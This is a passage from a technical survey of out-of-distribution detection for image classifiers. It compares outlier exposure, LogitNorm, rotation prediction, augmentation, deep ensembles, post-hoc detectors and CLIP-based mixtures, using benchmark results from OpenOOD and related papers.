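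DUQ has been much harder to scale. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that training DUQ with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet failed to produce a reasonable model. The gradient penalty was the suspected cause, and training worked after a switch to spectral normalization and careful tuning. Liu, Padhy and colleagues left DUQ out of their ImageNet comparison because such methods tended to restrict the network too much and lower its accuracy.

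The difficulty with DDU is estimating the density of the features. Liu, Padhy and colleagues consider such methods too computationally demanding for tasks with very many classes. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features, so a full covariance matrix for each of ImageNet's thousand classes would require about 2.1 billion distinct numbers, roughly 80 times as many as the network has weights. Each class also has only about 1,300 training images, too few to determine a matrix of that size. A single covariance matrix shared by all classes would avoid both problems, and some post-hoc detectors already use one with ordinary networks.

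## Changing the loss or the training images

A classifier trained only on its own classes has no examples of unfamiliar images to learn from. Prior networks add outlier images to the training data and use a new kind of output. Outlier exposure uses similar outlier images but keeps the ordinary softmax, so it only adds a term to the loss. Other methods use no outliers and instead change the loss, give the network a second task or distort the training images.

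### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, train the classifier on pictures of other things alongside the familiar images. For each of these outliers, the network should give every known class the same probability. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[-\log p_y(x)\bigr] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \log p_k(x')\Bigr],$$

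where $x$ is a familiar image with true class $y$, and $x'$ is an outlier. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second is smallest when the prediction for the outlier is flat, and grows as the network favors any class. With three classes, a flat prediction costs 1.10, while (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) costs 2.03.

For images, Hendrycks and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.5$, which had little effect on accuracy. They mostly trained a network the ordinary way first, then continued for ten epochs with the extra term, though including the term from the start could work even better. They still used MSP as the rejection score.

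Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers for the CIFAR and house-number classifiers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures from the web, and removed the pictures that also appear in the CIFAR sets. For classifiers of larger images, they used a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes and left out everything in ImageNet-1K. They chose $\lambda$ on separate validation outliers, so the unfamiliar test sets were not used for training or tuning.

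Averaged over the unfamiliar test sets, the AUROC of MSP rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. At the threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar images, the share of CIFAR-10 images wrongly rejected fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. Rejection also improved for images unlike the outliers. For example, a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at rejecting emojis.

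Artificial outliers were less useful. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to images, the network quickly memorized the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other kinds of outliers.

### How the choice of outliers changes the result

Outlier exposure did badly in the first version of OpenOOD and much better in version 1.5. The table gives near/far AUROC in percent.

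| Version | Familiar data | Outliers | MSP | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CIFAR-10 | All Tiny ImageNet training images | 86.9 / 89.6 | 76.4 / 75.2 |
| 1 | CIFAR-100 | All Tiny ImageNet training images | 80.1 / 77.6 | 63.7 / 71.0 |
| 1.5 | CIFAR-10 | 597 selected ImageNet classes | 88.03 / 90.73 | 94.82 / 96.00 |
| 1.5 | CIFAR-100 | 597 selected ImageNet classes | 80.27 / 77.76 | 88.30 / 81.41 |
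| 1.5 | ImageNet-200 | The other 800 ImageNet classes | 83.34 / 90.13 | 84.84 / 89.02 |

The results in version 1 were probably poor because many of the "outliers" showed familiar classes. Yang and colleagues had cleaned Tiny ImageNet's test images but used its whole training set as outliers. If the training set has the same mix as the uncleaned test images, about an eighth of the outliers were familiar images for the CIFAR-10 classifier and a quarter for the CIFAR-100 one.

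Such images give the network contradictory targets. Suppose a certain kind of dog picture appears equally often as a labeled dog and as an outlier. With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, the lowest loss comes from giving "dog" 70% and each other class 3.3%. A clear photograph of a dog then looks less familiar than it should. Classification accuracy can also fall. On CIFAR-100 it was 51.4%, compared with 77.1% for the ordinary network.

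UDG, another method in the same benchmark, uses clustering to filter familiar images out of the outlier set. With the same Tiny ImageNet images, it reached 91.9/93.4 on CIFAR-10. This supports the explanation, although UDG differs from outlier exposure in other ways and both results come from single runs. Yang and colleagues also say the other outlier methods weren't tuned for such mixed data.

For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues started from the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet. They used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to remove 203 classes related to CIFAR classes, which left 597. The remaining outliers shared no classes with the familiar images or the unfamiliar test images.

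Outlier exposure now beat MSP on near-OOD images by almost seven points for CIFAR-10 and by eight for CIFAR-100. But Zhang and colleagues point out that it helps mainly when the unfamiliar test images resemble the outliers. The outliers and one of the near-OOD sets, Tiny ImageNet, both come from ImageNet. Even if these two sets of images share no classes, a network could learn to recognize how ImageNet pictures look as well as what they show.

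The ImageNet-200 results fit this account. Outlier exposure gained 1.5 points on near-OOD images, which include SSB-hard, a set drawn from a larger version of ImageNet. It did 1.1 points worse than plain MSP on the far-OOD sets, which come from elsewhere. The dependence isn't complete, though, because the far-OOD AUROC for CIFAR-10 rose by about five points on digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

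Someone building a classifier should therefore check the outliers for familiar classes and then measure detection on unfamiliar images from a different source. Both steps get harder as the number of known classes grows. Zhang and colleagues didn't test outlier exposure on ImageNet-1K because suitable outliers that don't overlap with the test sets are hard to find.

### Softer targets for the outliers

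A flat target treats every outlier as equally unlike every known class. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AOE* that this discards useful information. If the known classes are cat, dog and truck, a school bus is more like a truck than a cat. But in their example, training with flat targets placed school buses closer to cats than to trucks.

Their method replaces the flat target with a softened copy of the network's own prediction, $q_T = \mathrm{softmax}(f(x')/T)$. The loss for an outlier then has two parts:

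$$d\bigl(q_T,\, u\bigr) + d\bigl(p(x'),\, q_T\bigr),$$

where $u$ is the flat prediction and $d$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The first part pushes the target toward flatness and the second pulls the prediction toward the target. The network learns the temperature $T$, within limits of 1 and 10, along with its weights. It uses $T$ only in training.

Suppose the network gives the school bus logits of 4 for "truck" and 0 for the other two classes, which makes it 96.5% confident. At $T = 4$ the target is 58% for "truck" and 21% for each of the others, which is much less confident but still favors "truck". A flat prediction would still minimize this outlier loss, but the loss pushes the network toward it more gently, which leaves more room for the similarities that the network learns from familiar images.

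Wan and colleagues tested this on OpenOOD v1.5 with the same outliers that Zhang and colleagues used. The values are near/far AUROC in percent for the version that trains the weights and the temperature together.

| Familiar data | Outlier exposure | AOE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.82 / 96.00 | 95.64 / 97.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.30 / 81.41 | 88.32 / 86.04 |
| ImageNet-200 | 84.51 / 88.21 | 85.57 / 89.24 |

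The largest gain was on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, where outlier exposure had been weakest relative to its near-OOD result. Much of that gain doesn't require a learned temperature. With $T$ fixed at 4.5, the far-OOD AUROC was 85.48%, though it varied by almost four points between runs and the near-OOD AUROC was slightly lower.

AOE reduces the problem on ImageNet-200 but does not solve it. Its far-OOD AUROC of 89.24% is still below the 90.13% of MSP on an ordinary network, although its FPR@95 is better, at 33.1% against 35.4%. LogitNorm, which uses no outliers, reached an AUROC of 93.31% and an FPR@95 of 25.3% in the same comparison.

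### LogitNorm

Scaling up the logits keeps lowering the cross-entropy loss even after the network has the right answer. Guo and colleagues pointed to this as the likely cause of overconfidence. If the true class has a logit of 4 and two others have 0, the loss is 0.036. Doubling the logits to (8, 0, 0) cuts it to 0.0007, though the network has learned nothing new about the image. The overconfidence can carry over to unfamiliar images.

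LogitNorm, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, removes the reward by dividing the logits by their length during training:

$$-\log \frac{e^{f_y/(\tau \lVert f\rVert)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k/(\tau \lVert f\rVert)}}, \qquad \lVert f\rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k f_k^2}.$$

The logits (4, 0, 0) and (8, 0, 0) now have the same loss, so the network can reduce the loss only by changing the direction of the vector. The small constant $\tau$ is necessary because, with ten classes, logits of length one give the top class a probability of at most 24%. Dividing by $\tau = 0.1$ raises that limit to above 99.9%.

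The table compares LogitNorm and rotation prediction, the method described next, with MSP on an ordinary network. The values are AUROCs in percent from Zhang and colleagues, except for the LogitNorm results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, which are from Wan and colleagues.

| Familiar data | MSP, near / far | LogitNorm, near / far | Rotation prediction, near |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 / 90.73 | 92.33 / 96.74 | 92.68 |
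| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 78.47 / 81.53 | 76.43 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 82.21 / 93.31 | 81.59 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.02 / 85.23 | 74.62 / 91.54 | 76.52 |

On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm matches outlier exposure on far-OOD images and comes within 2.5 points of it on near-OOD ones, without training on outliers. On datasets with more classes, LogitNorm still helps on far-OOD images but does worse than MSP on near-OOD ones. The energy score has a similar weakness but needs no retraining. On ImageNet-1K, LogitNorm beats the energy score by only two points on far-OOD images and trails it by one on near-OOD ones.

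The ImageNet-1K figures may understate what these methods can do. When no official network was available, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary one for 30 epochs at a low learning rate, so it probably still behaved much as it did before. They suggest that training methods may need larger networks or longer training at this scale.

### Predicting rotations

Rotation prediction trains the network on a second task, which is to predict whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A second final layer makes this prediction. To do this well, the network has to learn how its classes normally look, such as where a dog's legs are, even if that detail isn't needed to tell a dog from a truck. At test time, the system rotates a new image to all four angles. If the network predicts the angles poorly, the image is more likely to be unfamiliar.

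The method had one of the best near-OOD results on CIFAR-10 among methods that use no outliers, and it didn't lower accuracy there. On CIFAR-100, its near-OOD AUROC was almost four points below that of MSP. On ImageNet-1K, it was slightly better than MSP for near-OOD images and clearly better for far-OOD ones (90.0% against 85.2%). It also needs more computation because it processes four rotated copies of every image.

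The second task only makes sense if the familiar images have a right way up. Tissue slides and satellite pictures have no natural orientation, so the network would learn little from it.

### AugMix and PixMix

Augmentation changes the training images but not their classes. AugMix applies several random chains of simple operations to a picture, such as shearing it or reducing its colors, and blends the results with the original. PixMix blends training pictures with fractals and other complex patterns. Both methods were developed mainly to make classification more robust to altered images, but they can also help classifiers reject unfamiliar images.

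A possible reason, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that networks often rely on details, such as fine texture, that coincide with a class but don't define it. An unfamiliar image can contain the same details and so receive a confident prediction. Varying these details during training makes them less useful, so the network should rely instead on features that define the class.

In OpenOOD v1, PixMix had the best near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10, at 93.1%, but on CIFAR-100 it was slightly behind MSP on an ordinary network. Version 1.5 tested several augmentations on ImageNet-1K with MSP and with ASH, a post-hoc detector that removes weak feature activations and adjusts the rest. The last two columns show near-OOD/far-OOD AUROC in percent.

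| Training | Accuracy (%) | MSP | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.18 | 76.02 / 85.23 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 77.49 / 86.67 | 82.16 / 96.05 |
| PixMix | 77.44 | 76.86 / 85.63 | 78.92 / 92.17 |

AugMix improved all the results, raising near-OOD detection by 4.0 points with ASH and 1.5 points with MSP. PixMix gave a small gain with MSP but lowered far-OOD detection with ASH by 3.6 points. The effect of a training method therefore depends on the score used with it. These networks come from single runs, so differences of less than a point mean little.

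AugMix also helped when known classes appeared in a new style or quality. In the full-spectrum test on ImageNet-1K, it raised the near-OOD AUROC of MSP from 60.8% to 63.1% and that of SHE, a score that compares an image's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class, from 61.2% to 69.7%. It did not consistently improve far-OOD detection in that test.

### Does a more accurate classifier reject better?

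Many changes to training aim only at accuracy, and developers have often assumed that higher accuracy also improves rejection. Earlier studies supported this, but they usually compared networks of different architectures and sizes. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept the architecture and data fixed. They took 56 ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with different recipes, and paired each with 21 post-hoc detectors.

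The recipes included augmentation, contrastive learning, longer and more elaborate training schedules, and adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. None was designed to reject unfamiliar images. The eight test sets were OpenOOD's five near- and far-OOD sets for ImageNet, two sets of digits and clothing, and a set of synthetic images.

AUROC rose with accuracy among networks up to the ordinary network's accuracy of 76.19% (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, it fell very slightly as accuracy rose (−0.082). The correlation over all the networks was 0.04, so accuracy alone barely predicted how well a network rejected unfamiliar images. The rise at the lower end also comes mostly from adversarially trained networks, which lose accuracy and tend to have smaller gaps between their logits, so it is weak evidence that making an ordinary classifier more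 accurate will improve its rejection.

Higher accuracy may bring some benefit, at least for MSP. MSP's AUROC averaged 90.7% for familiar images the network classified correctly, but only 67.7% for those it misclassified. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by accuracy. If both values stayed the same, raising accuracy from 76% to 80% would raise the overall AUROC from 85.2% to 86.1%.

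Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularization, including mixup and a related method that pastes part of one picture into another, compresses the features and narrows the range of the top logits. This makes familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart, which can cancel the benefit of fewer mistakes.

The pairing of recipe and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either one did alone. Only the type of unfamiliar image accounted for more, at 34%. ASH and two similar detectors, ReAct and SCALE, performed at or near their best on the ordinary network, probably because their designers developed them on such networks. These detectors depend on activation patterns that newer recipes change, which may also be why ASH did worse with PixMix.

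SCALE still had the best average rank across the 56 networks. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, came second and was more consistent, averaging only 1.7 points below its result on the ordinary network. For a classifier trained with heavy augmentation or regularization, Krumpl and colleagues recommend either using a detector based on distances or feature statistics, such as the nearest-neighbor score or GRAM, or testing several detectors on that network. Their main study covers only ResNet-50, but a smaller test with vision transformers supported its main findings.

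## Ensembles and calibration compared with post-hoc detectors

A post-hoc score takes minutes to add to a finished classifier, while an ensemble requires training several more networks. Few researchers have run both on the same images. The first version of OpenOOD tests both, at least on small images.

### Results on the CIFAR sets

Yang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for every method and ran each once. The table shows AUROC in percent, with accuracy and running time for CIFAR-100.

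| Method | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | Accuracy (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 90.6 / 93.2 | 82.7 / 80.7 | 80.5 | 15,380 |
| Nearest neighbor | 90.5 / 92.8 | 79.9 / 82.2 | 77.1 | 85 |
| Highest logit | 86.1 / 88.8 | 81.0 / 78.6 | 77.1 | 57 |
| Temperature scaling | 87.9 / 91.0 | 80.5 / 81.4 | 76.8 | 33 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 87.3 / 90.4 | 80.1 / 79.4 | 77.1 | 9,856 |
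| MSP | 86.9 / 89.6 | 80.1 / 77.6 | 77.1 | 77 |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble and the nearest-neighbor score are practically tied. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble is 2.8 points better on near-OOD images and 1.5 points worse on far-OOD ones. Its accuracy on familiar images is also 3.4 points higher. The nearest-neighbor score can't improve accuracy because it doesn't change the classifier's predictions.

Yang and colleagues also ran four tests in which a network learns some classes of a data set and has to reject the others. The ensemble averaged 86.1%, the nearest-neighbor score 85.5%, the highest logit 85.3% and MSP 83.9%. So the ensemble was usually at or near the top on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, but a good scoring method on a single network came close.

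Later results with repeated training runs agree. Dereka and colleagues' five-model ensembles reached 91.07/93.55 on CIFAR-10 and 82.55/80.61 on CIFAR-100. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues report that the nearest-neighbor score reached 90.64/92.96 on CIFAR-10 and 80.18/82.40 on CIFAR-100.

This check is useful because single figures in version 1 can be far off. On CIFAR-100, the energy score got 71.3/68.0 in version 1 and 80.9/79.8 in version 1.5, while the highest-logit score hardly changed. The two scores normally behave alike because the largest logit dominates the sum in the energy, so the low figure probably comes from a fault rather than chance. A smaller oddity is that the accuracy listed for temperature scaling is 0.3 points below that of the plain network, even though temperature scaling never changes a prediction.

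Temperature scaling and dropout gained much less than the ensemble. Temperature scaling gained at most 3.8 points, on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, with a temperature that Yang and colleagues had picked for detection. In version 1.5 the corresponding gain was one point. Dropout added at most 1.8 points.

### ImageNet

Version 1 of the benchmark has no ImageNet result for ensembles because Yang and colleagues lacked the computing resources to train on it. The main table of version 1.5 leaves ensembles out. (Despite its name, the MDSEns method in that table combines distances from several layers of one network.) We therefore can't tell from the benchmark whether ensembles or post-hoc detectors work better at this scale, though it does show how much a post-hoc score can gain.

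On ImageNet-1K, with the same ResNet-50, ASH beat MSP by about ten points on far-OOD images, with an AUROC of 95.74% against 85.23%. On near-OOD images, which are harder to detect, ASH led by only about two points, 78.17% to 76.02%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers mostly designed and tested their detectors on far-OOD sets.

SCALE, a newer relative of ASH, does better on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. *COOkeD* lists its AUROCs from the OpenOOD leaderboard as 81.36% and 96.53%, respectively. The list also includes CombOOD, with a near-OOD AUROC of 95.22%, but *COOkeD* reports that attempts to get CombOOD's official code working failed. CombOOD also does better on near-OOD than on far-OOD images, which is unusual enough that the result should be checked.

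For comparison, Suteu and Şerban's ensemble of four fine-tuned transformers improved on a single one by 1.2 points on near-OOD images and 2.2 on far-OOD images. The architectures differ, and those four networks started from the same pretrained model, so separately trained ones might gain more. Still, averaging alone seems unlikely to match a ten-point gain on far-OOD images.

The leading detectors are less dependable than their ImageNet results suggest. On CIFAR-10, ASH had a near-OOD AUROC of 75.27% and a far-OOD AUROC of 78.49%, both more than 12 points below MSP. The nearest-neighbor score was among the best on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-1K its near-OOD AUROC was 71.10%, five points below MSP. In version 1, the ensemble beat MSP on every OOD test that included the ensemble, but none of those tests used ImageNet.

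### Compute, tuning and the score

In Yang and colleagues' running times for CIFAR-100, the ensemble takes about 180 times as long as the nearest-neighbor score, but these times include training for the ensemble and not for the network that the post-hoc scores reuse. Their quickest data-augmentation run, which trains one network, took 3,086 seconds, almost exactly a fifth of the ensemble's time, so the ensemble probably had five members. If the builder has to train the first network anyway, the ensemble takes about five times as long in total. If a trained network can be downloaded for free, nearly all of the ensemble's training is extra.

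Post-hoc scores can also be slow or require a lot of memory. Zhang and colleagues timed batches of 200 ImageNet images and found that several scores, including the nearest-neighbor score and ASH, could be orders of magnitude slower than a plain forward pass. ASH only trims and rescales activations, so better code would presumably remove most of its delay. The nearest-neighbor score has a more basic limitation because it must store features from the training images. For ImageNet's 1.2 million images and a ResNet-50's 2,048 features, this takes about 10 gigabytes, compared with half a gigabyte for five copies of the network. Keeping only a sample of the features would reduce this. Stored training features can also expose private data to an attacker.

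Tuning may favor the post-hoc detectors. Version 1.5 picks each detector's settings by AROC on validation images, some of them unfamiliar. For ImageNet, the unfamiliar ones are 1,763 pictures held out from OpenImage-O, and the rest of OpenImage-O is one of the three far-OOD test sets. For the CIFAR sets, they come from 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet, which is also a near-OOD test set. No image is used for both validation and testing, but a builder rarely has validation images from the same source as the unfamiliar images a system will meet in use. An ensemble scored by MSP or entropy has nothing to tune. Still, each detector has only one or two settings, so tuning probably explains little of a ten-point lead.

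Comparisons often give a single network a purpose-built score but leave the ensemble with MSP, which can put the ensemble at a disadvantage. When Dereka and colleagues switched their plain ensembles from the top averaged probability to the top averaged logit, the results on CIFAR-100 rose to about 83.3/82.0. This removed most of the ensemble's deficit against the nearest-neighbor score on far-OOD images, without retraining.

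### An ensemble scored by variance

In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) shows how much these choices can matter by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and testing them on house numbers, 50 CIFAR-100 classes unrelated to those in CIFAR-10, and random noise. The values are AUROCs in percent.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 classes | Noise | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, MSP | 85.93 | 82.66 | 91.35 | 86.65 |
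| Dropout, mutual information | 87.54 | 83.87 | 90.53 | 87.31 |
| Five networks, variance | 87.69 | 87.79 | 89.34 | 88.27 |
| One network, energy | 83.77 | 85.47 | 94.75 | 88.00 |
| One network, ODIN | 84.66 | 85.62 | 95.81 | 88.70 |
| One network, nearest neighbor | 85.03 | 84.87 | 99.11 | 89.67 |
| Ray's method | 93.72 | 90.79 | 100.00 | 94.83 |

The ensemble does worse on average than the nearest-neighbor score, but only because of the noise images. On the two sets of real pictures, the ensemble does better by almost three points.

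Ray scored the ensemble by summing the variances of the class probabilities across its members. Like mutual information, this score misses images that leave every member equally unsure. That may be why five networks did worse on the noise than one network with MSP. In Xia and Bouganis's tests on ImageNet classes, replacing mutual information with ensemble entropy raised the mean AUROC by almost five points. A gain less than a third as large would have brought Ray's ensemble level with the nearest-neighbor score.

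Another flaw favors the ensemble. The single network used for all the post-hoc scores was only 87.1% accurate, whereas a ResNet-18 in OpenOOD v1.5 reaches about 95%. The ensemble reached 95.3%, which five networks at 87% would be unlikely to achieve, so its members were probably much better trained. Because the two flaws bias the comparison in opposite directions, the table provides little evidence about whether an ensemble or a post-hoc score is better.

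Ray's own method takes features from two depths of the network and measures how far they are from the nearest class average, using Mahalanobis distance to account for how the features normally vary. A small extra network then combines this distance, a similarity measure and the softmax entropy into one score. Ray trained the extra network on familiar images, noise and 5,000 house-number images, so two of the three test sets come from sources used in that training. On the CIFAR-100 classes, which are the cleaner test, the method beat the ensemble by three points.

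The house numbers may have mattered less than one would expect. Ray's text says that leaving them out of training lowered detection on house numbers, but its table shows a rise from 91.63% to 92.22%. Training included the noise in both cases.

The title refers to CenterLoss, a loss term that pulls the features of each class toward a common center. Removing CenterLoss raised the mean AUROC from 93.66% to 94.83% in one run. Five runs with it ranged from 92.09% to 94.48%, so the difference could be mostly chance.

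### Post-hoc scores on several networks

An ensemble can be combined with a post-hoc score. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained five DenseNet-121 networks on ImageNet from different seeds and applied several detectors to the networks individually and in groups.

The single networks already gave reason to distrust comparisons based on one run. Their accuracies were nearly identical, between 74.25% and 74.46%. Yet with RankFeat, a detector that removes the dominant pattern from the features, the share of iNaturalist images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images ranged from 46.6% to 84.7%. Energy beat RankFeat by 31 points on one network and lost by 14 on another, so a test on a single network could have favored either detector.

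Fang and colleagues combine networks by averaging their logits or features, then computing the detector's score once. The table shows AUROC / share of unfamiliar images accepted, both in percent, averaged over their four unfamiliar sets (iNaturalist, Textures and two sets of scenes).

| Detector | One network | Four networks |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 82.1 / 67.0 | 83.7 / 63.9 |
| ODIN | 86.7 / 57.2 | 88.7 / 52.8 |
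| Energy | 86.6 / 56.2 | 89.0 / 50.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 67.6 / 78.4 | 76.2 / 71.8 |
| RankFeat | 85.8 / 55.4 | 91.3 / 37.7 |

One network scored with energy did better than four scored with MSP, and four scored with energy did better still. Xia and Bouganis's averaged energy gave the same ordering. The gain from combining energy with extra networks was nearly the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they correct partly different errors. As before, the second network brought the largest improvement, raising the AUROC of energy to 88.2%, two thirds of the way from the result for one network to the result for four.

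The MSP row may slightly understate the performance of an ordinary deep ensemble, because its scores come from averaged logits rather than averaged probabilities. Averaging logits lets a very confident member outweigh a doubtful one. For example, if two networks give one of two classes probabilities of 99% and 10%, the average probability is about 54%, but averaging the logits gives 77%.

RankFeat's large gain should be interpreted cautiously, because it was the least stable detector and so had the most to gain from averaging. Its good results also depend on the architecture. Its mean AUROC was only 71% on Fang and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks, and it was close to guessing on ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5. In addition, none of the four test sets here was near-OOD.

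Another way to combine networks is to reject an image if any of them classifies it as unfamiliar. *Enhancing the Power of OOD Detection via Sample Aware Model Selection* (Xue, 2024) does this with networks that differ in architecture and pretraining. Applied naively, this rule would reject too many familiar images. If five networks each wrongly rejected 5% of familiar images and their errors were unrelated, together they would reject 23%. The paper's method, ZODE, therefore uses p-values, which measure how unusual a score is among familiar images.

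Fang and colleagues compared ZODE with their own averaging method on four DenseNets, using the energy score. Averaging accepted 50.6% of the unfamiliar images and ZODE accepted 56.8%, but their AUROCs were almost equal, at 89.0% and 88.7%. The networks were also all of the same kind, while ZODE was designed for a varied collection in which one network may detect unfamiliar images that the others miss.

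Mixing architectures helps when the members are about equally good. Using the energy score, a ResNet-50 accepted 57.6% of the unfamiliar images, a DenseNet-121 accepted 54.2%, and the pair accepted 52.1%. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, a large network accepted 21.9% of house-number images and a ResNet-18 accepted 62.7%. Averaging their logits gave 27.5%, which is worse than the large network alone.

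One larger network sometimes rejects unfamiliar images better than an ensemble of smaller ones. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network accepted 25% of house-number images, while three ResNet-18s together accepted 66%, though the two were within three points of each other on three of the other four unfamiliar sets. On ImageNet, three DenseNets beat a ResNet-50 with about the same total number of weights (an AUROC of 88.7% against 86.7% with the energy score).

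### Transformers

Most post-hoc detectors were developed on convolutional networks, and their advantage doesn't always carry over to other architectures. Zhang and colleagues tested ready-made ImageNet networks and found that ASH and ReAct, the two best detectors on a ResNet-50, did much worse on two transformers. The transformers were about five percentage points more accurate than the ResNet but weren't clearly better at rejecting unfamiliar images. RMDS, a variant of the Mahalanobis distance, worked better on the transformers.

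Fang and colleagues' results for a small transformer, T2T-ViT-14, are a reason not to treat energy as a safe default. The values are mean AUROCs over the same four unfamiliar sets.

| Score | One transformer | Two transformers |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| Energy | 73.9 | 79.3 |

Energy was nearly ten points worse than MSP on the transformers, after being more than four points better on the DenseNets. Even two transformers with energy did worse than one with MSP. Adding the second network helped with both scores, so the benefit of averaging carried over to the new architecture.

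Broader pretraining seems to matter more than the transformer design. Zhang and colleagues also tested DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on a large set of unlabeled images, using a ready-made linear layer to classify its frozen features. It beat a transformer of the same size trained only on ImageNet in accuracy and in all their OOD tests.

### Adding a vision-language model

The members of a usual ensemble have all seen the same training images and labels. *COOkeD* describes a more varied combination that includes CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on images and their captions from the web. One network turns an image into a vector and the other does the same for text, so that a picture of a cat lies close to the words "a photo of a cat". The ensemble averages the probabilities of three classifiers:

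1. An ordinary network, trained on the familiar images.
2. CLIP without further training. It compares the image with a phrase for each known class, multiplies the cosine similarities by 100 and applies softmax.
3. A linear probe, which is one layer trained on CLIP's frozen image features.

The factor of 100 turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. Similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 give a top probability of 99.3% with the factor and 35% without it.

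The rejection score is the entropy of the averaged probabilities. The probe reuses CLIP's features, so only the ordinary network needs full training, and each image takes two passes, one through that network and one through CLIP.

This table compares the mixture with more conventional ensembles. Each entry gives accuracy / AUROC in percent, with the AUROC averaged over near- and far-OOD images. The number of trained weights excludes CLIP's own. In the noisy CIFAR-100 set, about 40% of the training images have wrong labels.

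| Classifiers | Trained weights (millions) | Noisy CIFAR-100 | Textures | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 62.22 / 77.90 | 79.46 / 81.23 | 69.23 / 79.24 |
| Three ResNet-18s | 35.1 | 66.29 / 81.13 | 80.98 / 83.34 | – |
| ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 | 123.8 | 69.16 / 85.03 | 83.37 / 85.82 | 79.97 / 84.00 |
| Probe alone | 0.5 | 71.21 / 76.91 | 83.70 / 88.71 | 74.61 / 80.72 |
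| ResNet-18, CLIP, probe | 12.2 | 74.60 / 84.04 | 84.57 / 87.95 | 77.26 / 84.08 |
| ResNet-50, larger CLIP, probe | 26.3 | 79.48 / 88.78 | 88.15 / 89.72 | 82.99 / 88.48 |

The mixture with a ResNet-18 beat three ResNet-18s by three to five points of AUROC, with about a third of the trained weights. It had no clear lead in detection over three different architectures, except on textures. It was much more accurate on the noisy labels because CLIP was not trained on them. A probe on CLIP features detected textures better, so someone with that kind of data could use the probe alone.

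On OpenOOD's standard tests, the mixture's advantage depends on the number of classes. Values are near/far AUROC in percent. The other member is a ResNet-18 trained from scratch for CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K | Accuracy, ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, MSP | 80.27 / 77.76 | 76.02 / 85.23 | 76.18 |
| One network, SCALE | 80.99 / 81.42 | 81.36 / 96.53 | 76.18 |
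| Mixture with CLIP B/16 | 85.37 / 89.51 | 76.28 / 93.48 | 79.76 |
| Mixture with the larger CLIP L/14 | 90.07 / 92.84 | 81.73 / 95.23 | 82.99 |

On CIFAR-100, even the smaller mixture detects unfamiliar images much better than the five-network ensembles do, especially far-OOD images. On ImageNet-1K, a ResNet-50 with SCALE detects them about as well as the larger mixture with far less computation, but the mixture is clearly more accurate at classification. In the full-spectrum test, where the familiar images include corrupted and restyled ones, the larger mixture had an accuracy of 74.3% and a mean AUROC of 75.4%, compared with 54.4% and 76.8% for the ResNet-50.

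CLIP's broad training may inflate these results, a concern that *ICONIC-444* raises about pretrained networks. Satellite images and close-up textures are a harder test for CLIP, which classified only 70% and 56% of the familiar ones correctly without further training. NegLabel, a detector that needs no training, adds words unlike the known classes to the labels CLIP can match to an image. With CLIP B/16, it reached a far-OOD AUROC of 94.65% on ImageNet-1K, but its near-OOD AUROC was only 65.85% on satellite images and 55.03% on textures. The mixture with a ResNet-50 reached 92.54% on the same satellite test and 79.40% on the same texture test.

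Equal weights can still hurt the mixture's performance. With a ResNet-18 as the trained network and MSP as the score, the probe alone beat the full mixture on near-OOD satellite images (96.32% against 94.30%) and textures (80.74% against 77.70%). Untrained CLIP scored only 72.50% and 59.63% on these images, so it probably lowered the average, much as the ResNet-18 did in Fang and colleagues' uneven pair. Fitting the weights on held-out familiar images, as Zhou and colleagues do for their pairs, might reduce this effect.

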